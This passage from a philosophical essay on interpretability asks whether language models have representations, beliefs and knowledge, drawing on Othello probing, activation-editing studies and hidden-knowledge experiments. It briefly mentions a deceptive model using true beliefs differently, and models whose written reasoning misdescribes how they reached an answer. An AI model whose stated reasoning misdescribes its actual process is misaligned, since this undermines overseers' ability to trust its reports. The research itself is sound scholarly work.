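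This is strong evidence for a vehicle, because the network's predictions changed with its activations while the list of moves, and so the network's relation to the actual game, stayed the same. It is also better evidence for content than the mouse's false fear of a box, because the supposed content predicts the result in detail. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello and which disc the researchers flipped can work out which moves will become legal, without knowing the network's weights. Li and colleagues also measured how much editing each square changed the probability of a given move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

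Someone who knew all the weights could make the same predictions without mentioning a board. Egan would add that the theory proper already includes the pattern's correlation with the board and its effect on later layers, so calling the pattern a representation of the board is still a gloss. The experiment also doesn't establish that the edited pattern is wrong, unless the pattern's function is to match the board.

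### Mine and yours

Linear probes did badly in the original study, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. They trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", meaning the current player's or the opponent's, instead of "black" or "white". Accuracy in the best layer rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

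To see why, suppose one activation is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. Then +1 corresponds to a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. Over a whole game, a linear probe can't determine the disc's colour from this activation alone, but a nonlinear probe can do so by combining the activation with whose turn it is.

The discovery made editing much easier. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the earlier method's 0.12. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

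This finding is mostly about the vehicle, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black". It also bears on content if, as Heemskerk proposes, a state's content is what the rest of the system can extract from it. Some parts of the network attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, so the network seems to use ownership in its computations. A deflationist can accept all this and say that "mine" is just the more convenient gloss.

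Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't rely only on the board to predict moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, and this happened more often towards the end. Perhaps a shortcut is enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board in these late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, so the pattern affects the predictions but can't fully explain them.

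### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns ideas that many philosophers share into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to be wrong about the property.

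A successful probe is enough for information. Suppose half of the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones. Before looking at the activations, we are uncertain by one bit. In general, where Z is the property and h the activations,

> information in h about Z ≥ uncertainty about Z − the probe's average loss.

If the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

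To test for use, researchers should erase this information and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it was using information about number, erasing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model switches to "was", the edit has disturbed its handling of tense. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activations, so Harding requires the edit to make every plausible probe for number less certain and leave the readings of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. In practice, researchers can check only a sample of probes and properties.

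Harding's test for misrepresentation is whether correcting a model's internal state also corrects its output. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers can edit the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, by this test it had been misrepresenting the word.

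The Othello experiments clearly meet the information criterion and nearly meet the use criterion, although the researchers replaced one encoded board with another rather than erasing it. Their edits also introduced errors into the network, whereas Harding's last test removes them. The network trained on human games would suit this test, because about one in twenty of its predictions is illegal. If the probes decoded a wrong board in those cases, and correcting it made the prediction legal, we would have found errors that the researchers had not introduced.

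Even then, something has to determine when the pattern is wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that mutual information can't do this. Suppose a model is continuing a letter by someone who thinks that whales are fish, and its activations encode "fish". The model is wrong about whales but predicts the letter well. Harding avoids this problem by letting the researcher stipulate the task, which determines what counts as an error. A realist such as Shea would want training to determine it. But Harding notes that models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that people then use them for tasks they weren't trained on.

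*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes representation too narrow. If a pattern represents number only relative to one task, we can't use the same attribution to explain what the model does in another. The objection is fair, because we attribute representations to a system largely to predict what it will do in new situations. The same work leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. A model can indeed represent a word correctly and still fail for some other reason, but without a standard of error, the tests for information and use establish only that a vehicle correlates with something and has effects, which is also true of the governor's arms.

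### When a state is like a belief

A pattern that tracks whether a noun is plural is far from a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for a language model to mark a claim internally as true or false and rely on that mark. Some critics say that a model trained only to predict words can't believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that tracking the truth may help a model predict words, just as it helped humans have descendants. They propose four standards, which an internal state can meet to varying degrees.

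| Standard | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs | Other properties can coincide with truth on the test sentences |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rephrasing | Many properties besides truth are coherent |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for cities, numbers and other subjects | One study found different directions for positive and negated sentences about cities |
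| Use | The model relies on the state as one would rely on a belief | What a belief leads to depends on the model's other states |

Accuracy poses a practical difficulty. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" to be true, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

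Researchers can easily add negations to the claims they use to test a probe, but other features that coincide with truth are harder to separate from it. The test needs claims whose truth nobody disputes, and such claims are usually easy to check online and widely believed. Researchers can test coherence on claims whose truth nobody knows, because a model that gives a 70% chance to the number of stars in the Milky Way being even should give a 30% chance to its being odd. But judgments about what most Westerners believe can be almost as coherent as judgments about what is true.

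Editing a model's internal state can sometimes show whether the model uses it as a belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it chooses the umbrella. Researchers then push its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. A general test is harder to design, because a deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does but uses them quite differently.

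Accuracy and coherence mainly constrain the content, since they help distinguish a mark for "true" from a mark for something else. Use supports claims about both the vehicle and the content when the edits have the right effects. Uniformity concerns whether there is a single kind of vehicle, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require it partly for the researchers' benefit. If better tools could read a scattered set of patterns, Herrmann and Levinstein would count those patterns as uniform too. Whether a model has a belief-like representation would then depend to some extent on the tools researchers have, which a deflationist will welcome.

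### How a vehicle could have parts

Nanda and colleagues' edits worked by simple addition, and many researchers suspect that models store most things this way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state this linear representation hypothesis as follows. If a network's activations h encode several concepts, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the lists of numbers that stand for them, then

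> h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

A sum doesn't depend on order. Suppose "chef" is (1, 3) and "linguist" is (2, 1). The two nouns then add up to (3, 4) in both "the chef will see the linguist" and "the linguist will see the chef", though the sentences mean different things. A model could have separate lists for "chef as subject" and "chef as object", but it would need an enormous number of lists, and these two wouldn't reflect that both concern chefs.

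Zhang and McCoy propose that networks combine a filler, such as "chef", with a role, such as "subject". They write f for fillers and r for roles, and ⊗ for multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other:

> h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), each filler lands in its own column:

| Sentence | Simple sum | Subject column | Object column |
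|---|---|---|---|
| The chef will see the linguist | (3, 4) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| The linguist will see the chef | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

In a real network, the columns may be mixed into one long list, but a linear probe can still separate them. This would explain why linear probes work so well.

The idea is decades old. To test it, Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers and fitted the formula to their activations. When they replaced the real activations with ones built from the formula, the networks gave the right output 99.97% of the time. They also fitted the formula to other models' activations for sentences in which one of 77 kinds of worker does something to another. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in activations in models designed to summarise text as lists of numbers, and more than 60% in three language models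 with between 8 and 20 billion parameters.

The replacement experiment is good evidence about the vehicle, because it shows that the later part of the network needs little beyond the structure in the formula. If the result extends to ordinary language, models have something like the reusable parts that Fodor expected, though without separate symbols for them. So far, Zhang and McCoy have used only fixed sequences and one sentence pattern. They chose these to be fairly sure in advance which concepts were present, so they assumed the content rather than testing it.

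Researchers often blur this distinction by calling both things "features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a "feature" may be a direction in a model's activations or what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues also question whether there is only one correct way to divide activations into parts. A popular method for finding features yields more or fewer of them depending on the researcher's settings. Many researchers treat this as a fault to fix, but Williams and colleagues think that different divisions may suit different purposes, as biologists study both organs and cells. This supports Mace and Roskies's suspicion that the choice of vehicle is no more independent of researchers' aims than the choice of content.

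### The right moves from the wrong board

If a network represents the Othello board, we might expect it to learn new things about the board quickly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained networks on a small sample of games with those labels, then looked at how the networks labelled other games. A network that represents the board should give the same label to games that reach the same board by different moves, and often give different labels to games that reach different boards.

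On both measures, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained to predict legal Othello moves. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had not made the transformer more likely to rely on the board when learning other tasks.

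Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by which moves were legal. Some networks that they trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. Every type of network they tested gave more similar labels to games whose final boards differed but allowed the same moves than to games whose final boards allowed different moves.

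They found a more striking gap with planets. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The transformer's predictions fitted a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and one formula made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

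These results don't show that the networks have no representations. Kepler predicted orbits without any notion of gravitational force, and he surely represented the planets. Further training also changes a network's weights, so a poor result may reflect how the network learns and not only what it had stored. The Othello edits remain good evidence that a pattern for the board affects which moves a network predicts. What Vafa and colleagues undermine is the inference from good predictions, or from a successful probe, to a single model of the world that the network uses for everything. They give no direct evidence about vehicles, but they do limit content. "These moves are legal" may describe what some networks track better than "the board looks like this". (The networks in these experiments were small and learned from one kind of data, so the results set no limit on what current language models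 can represent.)

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suggest a general reason for such gaps. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" representations, which store one ability as separate pieces, and to entangle those pieces so that abilities that should be independent interfere with one another. A network might, for example, count apples one way and oranges another, and get worse at spelling when someone improves its counting.

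Ordinary tests may not reveal this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe and still behave differently when we intervene. Imagine two networks that sort apples from lemons, trained only on round red apples and oval yellow lemons. A probe for "apple" works perfectly on both. But one network may respond to colour and the other to shape, and we won't know until we show them a yellow apple or edit their activations for colour. In that case, the probe has found a vehicle in each network, but labelling both vehicles "apple" gets their content wrong.

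### Mappings that fit anything

Interventions also have a weakness. To show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers look for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. They then change the activations that correspond to a step and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. If it does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be.

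For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and we want to know whether it starts by adding the first two or the last two. If every input produces different activations, we can write a huge table that lists, for each set of activations, the sum of the first two numbers and the value of the third.

When a network that adds three numbers is given 2, 3 and 4, the first two add up to 5 and the output is 9. We have a table that matches the network's activations to the sum of the first two numbers and to the third number. To change the sum from 5 to 7, we find activations that the table matches to 7 and 4, such as those for 1, 6 and 4, and swap them in. The output is now 11, as it should be if the network adds the first two numbers first. But a second table, which lists the first number and the sum of the last two, would pass the same kind of test, because we put the arithmetic into both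 tables.

This is the problem of Flint's rock again, and it is worse than the problem of Shagrir's circuit, which allowed only two readings. The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. Sutter and colleagues object that this restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and that without such an assumption we have no principled way to balance a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy. So an intervention is evidence for a vehicle with a particular content only if we have some reason to trust the mapping.

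The Othello experiments provide such a reason. The trick with the tables works by swapping in activations from some other real input. Li and colleagues' edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so no other game could have supplied the activations. Nanda and colleagues needed only one fixed direction for each change to a square, found by a probe trained on other games. It would be hard to encode the rules of Othello in a mapping that simple. Researchers who study beliefs or other states in large language models rarely have an equally exact list of what should change after an edit, and the choice of mapping is a much bigger risk for them.

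## Whether a model's knowledge depends on its internal states

Suppose researchers did have a mapping they could trust, and used it to find the state by which a language model treats "Berg is the mayor" as true. They still couldn't tell from this whether the model knows who the mayor is. The model's training ended in March, when Berg was mayor. In June she resigned and Costa took over. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same, so it answers "Berg" whether someone asks in May or in July who the mayor is. If the model knew who the mayor was in May, it had stopped knowing by July, though nothing inside it had changed.

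Inspecting a model's weights alone therefore can't establish that it knows who holds an office. The model is like the citizen who hasn't heard that Lincoln is dead. A model could also become right without learning anything. If it had been trained on a satirical article that called Costa the mayor, its answer would be wrong in May and right in July, but right only by luck, like the time on the stopped clock.

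The computer scientists' definition is stricter still, since a machine knows something only if it is true whenever the machine is in the same internal state. If May and July both count as possible, then even in May the model did not know that Berg was mayor. At most it knew that she was mayor in March, which is true in both months. A model that can search the web avoids this result, because a page naming Costa changes its activations, which are also part of its internal state. Someone who recorded the activations might see that the model had processed such a page, but not whether the page was accurate.

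The weights still matter. A mayor's name is arbitrary, so a model that reliably gets it right from memory must store it in its weights. But examining the weights can at best reveal something like a belief.

### How a model's words could refer

Even a belief about the mayor has to refer to her, and it isn't obvious how a network trained on text could have states about anything but text. Its inputs seem to be only strings of symbols, and facts about which symbols follow which don't determine what any of them stands for.

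In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied that people wrote these strings, using words that earlier speakers had already connected with things. In one of their examples, a man called Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. Gödel proved this, so the one thing Luke has heard about Peano is false. Yet his mistake is still about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people's uses to the mathematician. If Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, perhaps a language model can too.

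On this account, a model's weights don't determine what its words refer to either. Suppose writers on Earth and Twin Earth produced the same texts before anyone knew any chemistry, and developers on each planet later used them to train identical networks in the same way. The trained networks would have the same weights, but "water" would refer to H2O in the Earth network's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth network's.

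Ostertag (2025) objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that the philosophers who developed externalism never relied on history alone. Saul Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that whether language models have such intentions is an open question.

Ostertag also argues that a word's history doesn't settle its reference even for people. To explain why "water" refers to one thing and not another, we have to cite a difference between them. History distinguishes H2O from XYZ, since only H2O was around when people on Earth used the word. But every molecule of H2O contains an oxygen atom, so people who dealt with H2O also dealt with oxygen, and the history of "water" leads back to both. Adding that everyone defers to chemists doesn't help much, because chemists don't reserve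 the word for pure samples. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask doesn't mean pure H2O, while in some experiments even the mixture of isotopes matters.

The oxygen problem, however, applies to people's words as well as a model's. People do refer to water and not to oxygen, so something besides history must make the difference, perhaps what speakers intend or how they sort samples. Ostertag is right that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is too quick, because a model may lack whatever this is. But the model may not need to have it itself. Luke knows almost nothing that distinguishes Peano from other mathematicians, and he borrows what he lacks from people who know more. The dispute is then again about whether borrowing requires an intention. Baggio and Murphy give an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in *On the referential capacity of language models*. Anyone who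 agrees with Chomsky that a science of language needs no relation between words and things will think there is no such relation for a model to inherit.

### Starting from the answers

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think philosophers should begin with what anyone can observe when using a language model. The part of their argument that concerns knowledge has three steps:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them correctly. Asked for the capital of France, it gives Paris.
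2. If something consistently gets a range of questions about a subject right, it has knowledge of that subject.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.

Similar steps lead from answering to acting, and from acting to having intentions and goals. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, though, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes, they stay neutral on whether it is conscious. They treat each step as an inference rather than a definition, and think it is reasonable unless there is strong evidence against it. None of the steps depends on how the model works inside.

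This approach handles the change of mayor well. An answer is correct only if it matches the world, so the model's answer "Berg" is evidence of knowledge in May but not in July.

Critics object that a model has no senses, so it has no evidence for what it outputs and can't know anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that text is its contact with the world. If a user mentions the colour of her car, her statement is the model's evidence. They admit that this doesn't explain how a model knows that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. The training text contained that fact, but a network that doesn't yet understand English can't learn from being told things in English. They suggest that the model's disposition to continue a text in a certain way is itself evidence for the model, just as a sentence's sounding wrong is evidence for a native speaker that it is ungrammatical.

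The comparison with grammar is weaker than it looks, because what sounds right to English speakers largely determines what is grammatical in English, but nobody's dispositions make Ulaanbaatar the capital of Mongolia. A model's disposition to give an answer is good evidence that the answer is true only if training has made the disposition reliable, which varies by topic.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, dispute the argument's starting point. Cappelen and Dever say that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, but survives long exchanges with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent conversation wouldn't show that the impression was correct, because a better program might just produce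 a stronger illusion. This is a fair point about understanding, which users have to judge by impression. It is weaker against the claim about knowledge, because anyone can check how many answers are right.

Cappelen and Dever also deny that researchers could settle what a model thinks by examining its internal states. They argue that an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state.

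Cappelen and Dever argue against necessity with an example about grammar. Imagine a speaker who produces sentences by shortcuts, such as swapping words in sentences she remembers. Another part of her brain contains the rules of grammar, and occasionally checks her sentences and corrects the shortcuts. A scientist who watched her brain while she talked would find only the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think she is still following the rules, and would be even if a linguist standing beside her did the checking. Similarly, a model's reasoning steps might be somewhere other than where researchers look.

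To argue against sufficiency, they discuss a common way of finding out what part of an image classifier does, constructing the picture that activates it most. If the picture looks like a dog's snout, researchers may call that part a snout detector. But the picture is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the word "snout". Similarly, if the neurons that fired whenever someone thought about Aristotle happened to form the shape of Argentina, that person wouldn't be representing Argentina.

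They are right that labelling a picture doesn't give a state content, but researchers who edit a state and correctly predict what changes have done more than label it. A finding can also be good evidence of something without being necessary or sufficient for it. Doctors take patients' temperatures when they suspect flu, even though some people with flu have no fever and fevers have other causes.

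Cappelen and Dever ask Anthropic's model Claude how many ways a four-person race can end with exactly one tie, between exactly two people. Claude correctly answers 36, since there are six possible pairs and, for each pair, six orders in which the pair and the other two people can finish. Cappelen and Dever take this as a sign that Claude reasoned to the answer, but they concede that it could have recalled it from memory. Researchers could try to find out which it did by changing the numbers in the question, or by looking at what happens inside the model between question and answer.

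### Reading attitudes from the mechanism

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls for researchers to work out what a system believes and wants from its mechanisms. He proposes a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log would record that its goal is to win, that it judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and that it therefore makes the move its goal.

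Finding out which concepts are active in a model would not be enough to tell what it represents, or whether it treats what it represents as a fact or a goal. The concepts of killing and of humans are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a model that represents certain people as often being denied loans might be recording a fact about banks or aiming at that outcome.

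Chalmers adapts the problem from the philosopher David Lewis. In 1974, Lewis imagined someone who has all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had set a similar task the year before, but allowed only facts about behaviour. For an AI system, Chalmers starts from the computational facts, such as its weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Nobody could carry out Lewis's task for a real person, but researchers can record nearly everything that happens in a network. On Chalmers's account, a network's standing beliefs would be in its weights and its current judgements in its activations.

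He finds that each of the main existing methods supplies only part of such a log:

- Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advises people who want to see the tower to fly there. But if they give it the words "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit has changed something narrower than a belief.
- Someone who trains a probe has to choose a proposition beforehand and know when it is true. A thought log should also include thoughts that nobody expected.
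- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, don't need a list of propositions. One such study used 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But most of those that people can interpret resemble concepts, not whole thoughts.
- Models that write out their reasoning already do so in sentences, but the sentences can misdescribe the process that led to the answer, and leave much of it out.

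Chalmers considers the objection that externalism makes the project difficult, since Oscar and his double would need different logs. He replies that researchers can include facts about the environment when they have them and otherwise record narrow content, for instance by writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He thinks recording narrow content would lose little explanatory power for most purposes.

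That works for belief but not for knowledge. A log could truthfully record in both May and July that the model judges Berg to be mayor. Nobody could mark the entry as knowledge without finding out who was mayor, and no narrow substitute would help, because the model's internal states are the same in both months. Chalmers can accept this, because the attitudes he mainly wants to log, such as belief, desire, intention and degree of confidence, don't require their contents to be true.

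The facts about a system may allow more than one log. A program that makes a losing chess move might want to win and have misjudged the position, or it might want to lose and have judged the position correctly. Its other moves, and the way it calculates them, would usually rule out one of these interpretations, but may not always. The tables that matched one adding network to two different algorithms show that more than one interpretation can fit. Chalmers says that a description of the algorithm will often predict a model's behaviour better than a description of its attitudes, but that attitudes are easier for people to understand, give the system's reasons and capture generalisations that the algorithm misses.

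In practice, the two approaches overlap. Chalmers relies on behaviour whenever he asks what changes after an edit. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers also learn from behaviour what there is to explain, and that how a model fails can reveal which method it was using. Friedman and Duede also call for behavioural evidence in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). The approaches lead to different conclusions when a model's answers point to one belief and its internal states to another.

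### Right answers that a model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases. They tested whether language models hold more facts internally than their outputs reveal, and they began with a definition of knowledge that applies to both. For any question, they took a set of plausible answers and paired each correct one with each incorrect one. They then scored every answer using some information from the model:

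> knowledge of the answer = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

Scoring answers at random would get about half the pairs right. The definition makes knowledge relative to a scoring method, so how much a model knows can depend on whether the method uses its outputs or its activations. If a method that uses activations does clearly better than every method that uses outputs, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

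They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma) on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it had not come up. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

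Two of the output-based scores measured how likely the model was to generate an answer. The third measured how likely it was to say "yes" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations after it had processed the question and the answer. The table gives Gemma's scores for one question, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

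| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "yes" when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | Almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | Almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

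The probe did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its score was on average 40% higher than the best output-based method's (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it, and we then say that she knew it all along. But recognising a name is a behaviour, and the nearest equivalent for a model is answering "yes" when someone proposes the right answer. This was the best output-based method in every comparison, so some of what a model fails to generate does show up in its behaviour. The 40% is what the probe found beyond that.

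The probe can't have supplied the facts. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that overlapped with the test, so it couldn't have learned who makes the B58. They also used mostly questions that the model could answer, each paired with one right and one wrong answer, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones and not just to detect when the model was unsure. The activations must therefore already contain the information that distinguishes "Volvo Buses" from "BMW", in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract.

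It is less clear that the model knows the answer. In Newell's terms, knowing requires access as well as storage, and here the researchers provided the access by training the probe and giving it the right answer to examine. The experiment included no interventions, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the information. Gekhman and colleagues mention that other researchers have steered models into correctly answering questions they had previously got wrong, which suggests that a model's later layers can sometimes use such information when someone intervenes.

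A model can also rank answers correctly without believing any of them. By the definition, Gemma has perfect knowledge of who makes the B58, but the probe gives the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", less than a 50% chance of being right. When Gemma is asked directly, it rates "Volvo Buses" as almost certainly correct, and "BMW Group" as equally likely to be correct. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as a rough account, that a language model believes something because it is disposed to say it. By that standard, Gemma believes that BMW makes the bus, at least when asked an open question. Chalmers thinks that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt probably makes different judgements at different times. That fits Gemma's outputs better than a single hidden belief that Volvo Buses makes the B58.

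There may also be less hidden knowledge than the gap suggests. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible method based on outputs, but the researchers tried only three main ones. They trained the probe on labelled examples and chose the layer where it worked best, but they asked each question in only one wording and didn't try to find the best prompts. Better prompts might have brought out some of the same facts. But the researchers also tried only one kind of probe, and a better one might have found more.

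They also measured how much these facts could improve the models' answers. When the models chose the most likely word at each step, they got 21.2% of the questions right on average. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have chosen correctly 32.0% of the time. For the additional questions it would have got right, the models could apparently distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones but almost never produced it.

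Even this internal measure depends on the world. The correct answers came from a database, and they can change when a musician switches labels or a person remarries. If a singer in the test signs with a new label, the model's "internal knowledge" may fall without any change inside the model, because the probe will score the same activations in the same way and may therefore rank an answer that is now wrong first.
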